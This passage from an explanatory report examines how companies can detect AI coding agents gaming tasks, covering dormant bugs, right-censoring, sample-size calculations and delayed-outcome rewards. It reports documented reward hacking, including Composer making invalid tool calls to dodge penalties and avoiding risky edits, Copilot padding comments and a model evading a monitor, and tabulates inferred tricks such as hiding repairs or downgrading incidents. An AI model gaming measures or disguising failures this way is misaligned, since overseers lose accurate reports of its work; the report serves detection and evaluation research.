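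The first two rows give failure rates because what each measure counts determines its delay. The medians in the other rows cover only events that happened before the study ended. Most of the lines that Rahman and colleagues followed had not changed by then, so the typical line lasts much longer than 40 days.

### Defects missing from recent data

*An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) examined 20 open-source systems from the Apache Software Foundation. It calls a bug dormant if it enters the software in one version and nobody reports it until after the next version is out. In the median version, 33% of the new bugs were dormant. Of the files that appeared clean in a version, a median of 29.4% contained a bug reported later.

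Developers fixed dormant bugs in a median of 5 days after a report, compared with 8 days for other bugs, so the delay comes from finding the fault rather than repairing it. Chen and colleagues also read 714 bug reports and found that dormant bugs mostly came from corner cases and wrong control flow, while other bugs mostly came from functions that did their main job incorrectly. The hard-coded yen line resembles a dormant bug because it fails only outside the one case the test checks.

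A count of known defects is therefore least complete for the newest code. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi, 2020) studied 19 Apache projects with more than 4,000 bugs and measured how many defective classes (units of code) looked clean because nobody had yet found their defects. On average, over half of the defective classes looked clean unless the researchers excluded more than the latest 20% of releases. In most projects, over a quarter still looked clean after they excluded the latest half.

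Checking too early can only undercount defective files, because a later discovery never turns a defective file into a clean one. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) describes a file from the project BookKeeper that looks clean in the seventh and eighth releases, but a check after the eleventh shows that it was defective all along.

The same researchers trained 15 kinds of model to predict which classes contain defects. The models performed better when the training data left out classes that looked clean in the latest release but kept those already known to be defective. Recall, the share of defective classes that a model finds, rose by about 30%. Although this exclusion helps when training a model, it would inflate a failure rate. If 10 of last month's 1,000 merges have failed so far and a team drops the other 990 as unreliable, its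 calculated failure rate is 100%.

### Why last month's merges look too good

Statisticians call an observation right-censored when the study ends before the event happens. If the agent merged the yen fix on 20 June and the team counts its failures on 30 June, the team knows only that the fix lasted ten days. Recording it as a success would assume that nothing will go wrong later. Last month's merges include many such cases, so they look better than older merges even if their quality is the same.

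In Qu's data, kernel bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years. This comparison is misleading because Qu collected the data in January 2026, when no bug from 2022 could have lasted ten years. Qu therefore considers it fairer to compare the share of bugs found within one year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022, and calls this rise real progress.

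The 0% in that comparison is a result of the method. Linux developers began to name the responsible commit in October 2013, so a bug from 2010 could enter the data only if it lasted nearly three years. The 69% will fall as people find more bugs from 2022, because its denominator includes only the bugs found so far. Another 3,000 would lower it to 54%.

A team that studies merges can avoid the second problem because it knows how many changes it merged each month. It can group merges by month and count how many in each group have failed by a given age. In the invented example below, each month has 1,000 merges, all on its last day, and the team counts the failures on 30 June.

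| Month of merge | Failed within 30 days | Failed within 90 days | Failed within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| March | 14 | 25 | Not yet known |
| May | 14 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The 30-day column shows that failures rose by 40% between December and March and stayed at the higher level. A dashboard that showed every failure recorded so far would make quality look as if it had recently improved, with 25 failures for December, 25 for March and 14 for May.

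### What equal ages cost

The simplest way to compare merges at the same age is to leave out those that are too recent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required 30 days of follow-up, which reduced their 6,774 agent PRs to 4,505. This excluded 67 of Claude Code's 130 PRs, because most of its work was recent. A 180-day minimum might leave no data for the newest agents.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator wastes less data, because last month's merges still help estimate the failure rate over the first 30 days, while older merges are used to estimate the rest of the curve. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also used this method. Including every merge up to the shared cut-off, they estimated that 4.5% of agent PRs and 2.6% of human PRs had a verified fix by day 30. The method assumes that new merges will fail as older ones did, which may be wrong if the team has changed agents in the meantime.

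The age of a merge matters especially when comparing agents with people, because agent work has grown so fast. Gupta's data on AI authorship run from February 2025 to April 2026. If the total number of merges had been the same every month, 65% of the agent merges would have come from the last four months, compared with 23% of the others. A failure rate over the whole period would make agents look better because their merges had had less time to fail.

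Xia and Miller checked whether this affected their results. They repeated their analysis for August 2025 to May 2026, when both agents and people had contributed plenty of code, and compared the two groups at 90, 180 and 270 days. The differences matched those for the full period in direction and size.

Even when changes are compared at equal ages, the results may arrive after the agent has been replaced. A company that waits 180 days to count bug fixes may by then be using a newer model that games its tasks much more or much less. Luo and colleagues found such a gap between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older agent's code remains in the product, so the late results still help a team decide which old changes to inspect, but they are weak evidence about its current agent. The fast signals describe the current agent better but miss the faults that take longest to appear.

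### How many merges it takes to see a rise

Suppose a company wants to know whether developers revert its agent's merges more often than human ones, and the agent games a share g of its merges. Let p₀ be the revert rate for human merges and r the rate for gamed ones. If the agent's honest merges fail as often as human merges do, its overall rate is:

p₁ = (1 − g) × p₀ + g × r

The number of merges needed in each group is then approximately:

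n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

For reverts, Gupta's human rate gives a p₀ of 2.72 per 1,000. In the earlier example of 100 gamed merges, the team could trace 7.2 through reverts and 16.8 through follow-up fixes. Those two rates are invented, so the results below show the scale of the problem and are not forecasts. The human rate for verified fixes is the 2.34% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. If the agent games 2% of its merges, the calculation is:

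| Per 1,000 merges | Linked reverts | Verified fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate (p₀) | 2.72 | 23.4 |
| Rate for gamed merges (r) | 72 | 168 |
| Agent's overall rate (p₁) | 4.11 | 26.3 |
| Rise due to gaming (p₁ − p₀) | 1.39 | 2.89 |
| Merges needed in each group (n) | About 28,000 | About 45,000 |

Verified fixes require more data than reverts, even though they occur after more than twice as many gamed merges, because ordinary merges are also fixed much more often than they are reverted. This higher background rate makes the extra cases harder to distinguish.

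With 28,000 merges in each group, the company would expect 76 reverts of human merges and 115 of agent merges. The difference of 39 is 2.8 times its standard deviation of about 14, which is just enough for 80% power. The company would also expect 655 fixes to human merges and 736 to agent merges. That difference is larger, at 81, but is only 2.2 times its standard deviation of about 37.

If the traceable reverts of gamed work came on top of a higher background rate, such as Kraishan's human rate of 11.5%, the company would need many more merges, nearly a million in each group.

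An auditor would still find more individual cases by tracing fixes than by tracing reverts. Of the 560 gamed merges expected among the 28,000 agent merges, fixes would expose about 94 and reverts about 40. But gaming would be behind 35% of the reverts and only 13% of the fixes.

### When the assumptions change

The number of merges the company needs depends heavily on how much the agent games. If the agent games half as much, the rise is half as large, and the company needs almost four times as many merges because the formula divides by the square of the rise.

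| Share of merges gamed | Merges per group, linked reverts | Merges per group, verified fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 377,000 | 697,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 177,000 |
| 2% | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| 5% | 5,800 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 2,200 |

Unmarked agent work in the human group has a similar effect. Suppose that 30% of the "human" merges are by agents that game 2% of their work. The measured human revert rate is then 0.7 × 2.72 + 0.3 × 4.11 = 3.14 per 1,000, and the measured rise shrinks from 1.39 to 0.97. The company would need about 60,000 merges per group instead of 28,000 to detect the rise in reverts, and about 94,000 instead of 45,000 to detect the rise in fixes. Xia and Miller warn of the same bias in their own data.

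The formula also treats merges as independent, although merges in the same repository tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of merges per repository and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 merges per repository, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the number of merges required.

The most doubtful assumption is that honest agent work fails as often as human work. In Gupta's data, developers reverted 1.53 fewer Codex PRs per 1,000 than human PRs, and 0.78 more Devin PRs. Differences of this size can come from the choice of tasks or projects, and they are comparable to the 1.39 reverts per 1,000 PRs that gaming would add. More data would make the estimate of a difference more certain but wouldn't show its cause. A company could reduce the problem by comparing two versions of the same agent in the same repositories,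 on similar tasks and using PRs of equal age.

### Who could see it

A company that serves many development teams has enough data to detect the rise in reverts. Gupta counted 674,880 human merges and 198,969 Claude merges among Greptile's customers in a single month. Compared against that many human merges, about 17,000 agent merges would be enough. Codex also passed that number within the month, with 25,948, while Devin, with 11,131, would need two months and Cursor, with 7,335, would need three. The companies that host code or make the agents may have similar amounts of data.

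For a single employer, the wait depends on its size. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each active developer had about 44 PRs a month by April 2026. If half of these came from agents and half from people, and all of them merged, 1,000 developers would produce the required 56,000 merges in under six weeks. A hundred developers would need just over a year, and ten would need more than a decade. Each company would then have to wait for the last merges to reach the chosen age. All but the largest would probably change agents before they had a result.

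Individual open-source projects have far too few agent changes to detect gaming. The repositories that Xia and Miller studied had an average of 170 agent commits over 13 months, and the busiest had 2,397. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues pooled many repositories and had about 6,000 PRs in their main comparison. On the assumptions used here, that is enough to detect gaming only if it affects about 9% of merges or more. Gaming at about that level would produce the gap they found between agents and people, but so would a slightly higher rate of honest mistakes among agents.

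A small team would do better to inspect its merges directly. If the true gamed share is about 2%, a random sample of 750 merges estimates it to within about one percentage point, provided the auditors recognise gaming when they see it. The team could start with last month's merges, since auditors don't have to wait for them to fail.

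## What happens when agents are judged or trained on these measures?

A company can use these measures to judge or train an agent, as well as to observe its work. It can relabel a completed task as a failure once the team has reverted or repaired the change, which lowers the agent's recorded success rate. It can also include the later outcome in the training reward, so that the agent becomes less likely to repeat whatever led to the failure. Both uses create an incentive to improve the figures without improving the work.

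### Correcting the record

Suppose the yen ticket closed as a success on 20 March and a developer repaired the refund code on 3 May. The company would do better to add a second dated entry than to overwrite "success" with "failure". The March entry records what the tests and the reviewer accepted, so the company can compare the two to see which checks missed the fault. The May entry should be labelled "repaired" rather than "gamed", since most changes that fail later contain honest mistakes.

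Relabelling requires a stored link from the task to the merged change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, had to reconstruct this link from users' conversations with the agent OpenHands. They divided the conversations into segments, each running from a user's request until the agent declared it was finished. They then searched the output of the agent's commands for commit hashes, which connected segments to commits and commits to PRs. They left segments with ambiguous links unlabelled. Of 151,837 segments, 6% got a label for whether the PR merged and 4% got one for how much of the code survived. A company that writes the ticket number into every agent PR could presumably label a much larger share of its tasks.

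The company also has to choose a waiting period in advance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system for training code completion. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the suggestion is good and the user needs 12 seconds to read it. Merged PRs can produce the opposite error. A 30-day rule would record the yen fix as a success, although it needed repair after 44 days. A label such as "no failure within 30 days" is more accurate than "success", and the company can check again at 180 days.

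Finally, there has to be a rule for sharing credit or blame among several changes. Wang and colleagues share credit by lines:

survival of a segment = (its lines still in the merged PR) ÷ (all lines it added or modified)

Suppose the agent writes 40 lines of refund code in the first segment, the user asks for a different approach, and only 10 of those lines remain at the merge. In the second segment, the agent adds 20 lines, which all remain. The segments score 0.25 and 1, whereas a label based on the merge alone would count both as full successes.

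This score ignores everything after the merge, so the hard-coded yen line would get a perfect 1. The company needs a separate rule to assign blame for later failures. If the May repair deletes the agent's one line and rewrites nine lines by a colleague, splitting the blame by lines gives the agent 10%, splitting it equally gives it 50%, and blaming every contributor in full gives it 100%. Splitting by lines works poorly for gamed work, because a gamed fix may be a single line. Full blame is reasonable if the label only selects changes for inspection, since a wrong label wastes little of an auditor's time, but in training it would punish the agent for its colleagues' mistakes.

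### Training on real use

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. For coding agents, the reward usually comes from tests in a simulated environment. Cursor has also based rewards on its customers' behaviour.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes training Tab, which suggests the developer's next edit, on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing one is better than showing nothing only if p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Part of the higher rate probably comes from showing nothing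 in doubtful cases. That was the intention for Tab, but an agent that raised its success rate by avoiding difficult tickets would be less useful.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained Composer, the model behind its own coding agent, on rewards derived from users' responses. Most of these responses arrived within an hour of an edit, and Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether persistence was also part of the reward.

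Composer learned to game its reward in two ways. Cursor initially discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, because the share of responses with edits would otherwise have dropped steeply.

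Wang and colleagues had good reason to leave ambiguous segments unlabelled. But if training on relabelled completions ignores unlabelled work, an agent can gain by making its failures hard to link to its work.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with code completion. The company originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added a measure of how many accepted characters the developer kept. An early version trained with reinforcement learning produced overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments.

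Cursor also measures an agent's "Keep Rate", which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the share of its changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The company uses this rate to compare versions of the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. It also uses a language model to read users' replies, treating a pasted error report as a sign of failure and a move to the next feature as a sign of success. A developer who sees the yen test pass will move to the next feature, so the gamed fix would count as a success on this second measure.

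### What delay does to training

Wang and colleagues come closest to training an agent on code survival. They fine-tuned a model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived intact to the merge. It then solved 252 of 500 benchmark tasks, compared with 233 before the training and 231 after training on an equal number of random segments. The gain is small and may not be due to survival alone. The random segments came from the whole dataset, where few segments were linked to merged code, so part of the gain could come from choosing work that ended in a pull request.

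Merged code alone can be poor training data. GitHub first trained its model for suggesting edits on internal PRs, and that model was overcautious and performed worse than an untuned one. One reason GitHub gives is that PRs contain almost no examples of edits the model should not make. Relabelled completions could supply some such examples for training agents.

Failed attempts can still contain a lot of competent work, so deleting them from the training data isn't necessarily the best approach. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* labels parts of coding sessions by whether the user's next message was positive, neutral or negative. Average benchmark performance was 41.8% when training treated all parts equally, 37.2% when it ignored the negative ones, and 44.4% when it gave the negative ones slightly less weight.

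None of these accounts describes a reward based on reverts or incidents. Jain explains one obstacle, which is that the standard training method needs data from the model's current version. If Cursor released a version every five hours, an outcome measured 30 days later would arrive 144 versions late.

A company can avoid the wait by training a second model, called a critic, to predict the outcome from the session log. Wang and colleagues' best critic scored 0.69 at predicting code survival, where guessing would score 0.5. An agent trained on the critic's scores would be optimizing for a prediction instead of the real outcome. *The Verification Horizon* warns that a reward model learned from user feedback is a fixed, incomplete approximation of what users want, which stronger agents tend to exploit.

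### How large a penalty?

A simple calculation shows why a delayed penalty may not be enough. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each merge and loses L for each merge that the company later traces to a failure. Honest attempts merge 60% of the time and gamed ones always do. The company traces failures to 5% of honest merges and 24% of gamed ones, as in the earlier invented example. The expected rewards per ticket are:

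honest = 0.6 × (1 − 0.05 × L)

gamed = 1 − 0.24 × L

Without a penalty, gaming earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.6. Taking back the reward for failed merges (L = 1) reduces these to 0.76 and 0.57, so gaming still earns more. Honest work earns more only when the penalty for a traced failure exceeds about 1.9 times the reward for a merge.

If the gamed code also hides its errors, the share of gamed merges that are traced could fall to 4.8%, as in the earlier variant of that example. The penalty would then have to exceed 22 to make gaming worse than honest work. But above 20, honest work has a negative expected reward and the agent would do better to decline every ticket, so no penalty makes honest work the best choice. Tracing more of the gamed merges, or catching them before the merge, would help more than a larger penalty.

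### Better figures without better work

The table lists ways to improve each measure without doing better work. "Documented" means developers observed a model using the method in training. "Inferred" means the method follows from how the measure works.

| Measure or reward | How it could improve without better work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users' responses to edits | Make an invalid tool call on a task that will probably fail | Documented by Jackson and colleagues |
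| Users' responses to edits | Ask a question instead of making a risky edit | Documented by Jackson and colleagues |
| Reward for useful completions | Pad the code with comments | Documented by GitHub, for completion and not agents |
| Revert rate | Repair the fault quietly with a new change | Inferred |
| Churn and survival | Put code in a new file that nobody needs to touch, or copy a function instead of changing it | Inferred |
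| Follow-up fixes | Title the repair as a feature, or merge it after the waiting period | Inferred |
| Reopened bugs | Close the second complaint as a duplicate, or relabel it as a feature request | Inferred |
| Change failure rate | Split one release into many deployments, which dilutes the failures | Inferred |
| Rework rate | Hold the repair until the next planned release | Inferred |
| Incident count | Lower the severity of a report, or catch the error and report success | Inferred |

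Several of the inferred methods of gaming these measures are also ordinary good practice. Small deployments are easier to check, and a quiet repair may be the fastest way to help a customer. An improvement in the figure therefore doesn't show whether the agent gamed it or followed good practice.

An agent can learn to game a measure only through what it controls. One that writes code and PR titles could learn to avoid frequently edited files or the word "fix". People usually decide how to split a release or grade an incident, but they may also want to make the agent look good if they chose it or sell it. The line between what agents and people control is also becoming less clear. Heule and Katz describe a weekly automation in which a model searches Cursor's logs and creates or updates tickets, and agents then start on many of the fixes. Nothing in their account suggests gaming, but if training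 rewarded such a system for a low bug count, it could lower the count by changing tickets as well as code.

### Which measures to keep out of training

The main argument for training on delayed outcomes is that every check made when the work is completed has gaps that an agent can learn to exploit. *The Verification Horizon* describes four such checks. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. AI judges that scored web pages from code and screenshots led the model to write ever longer code. Users know best what they wanted but rarely say so, and 76.6% of their follow-up messages were neutral. An AI agent that tests whole projects sometimes repaired the code before grading it, which hid the fault.

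Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which it trained on far more synthetic tasks than the previous version. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell that its simulated environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward. An agent can't inspect customer complaints that won't arrive until next month. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempt at gaming becomes something like a bug report. Their argument is persuasive for failures that users notice, such as a model that stops editing, but less so for the yen line, which looks fine for the first hour.

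The argument for holding some measures back is that training on a measure makes it less informative. During the Qwen Team's training, for example, a monitor penalised suspicious actions, such as looking up the original fix. The share of benchmark tasks that the model passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. But the monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a model that had learned to evade it would also have scored well. The team did keep updating the monitor to catch newly discovered tricks, which makes evasion harder.

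Choosing between versions applies a milder form of the same pressure. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over one summer before releasing a later one that passed its live comparison. If a company shipped the candidate with the lowest revert rate out of thirty equally good ones, chance alone would put the winner's rate about two standard errors below the average. The company would need fresh data or a different measure to tell whether the winner was better.

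Frequent signals, such as users' responses, code survival over a few weeks and verified follow-up fixes, seem suitable for training as long as somebody monitors for side effects. Incidents, failures that appear after several months and audit results are better kept out of training. They are too rare and too late to teach an agent much, so training loses little without them. Keeping audits out is particularly important because hidden errors lower all the other counts together.

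The company can then compare the two groups. Suppose that after a year of training on follow-up fixes, the 30-day fix rate has halved, but audits of similar tickets still find gaming in 5% of merges. The agent is still gaming tasks, and the fix rate may have fallen because it makes fewer honest mistakes or because its gamed work now takes longer than 30 days to fail.
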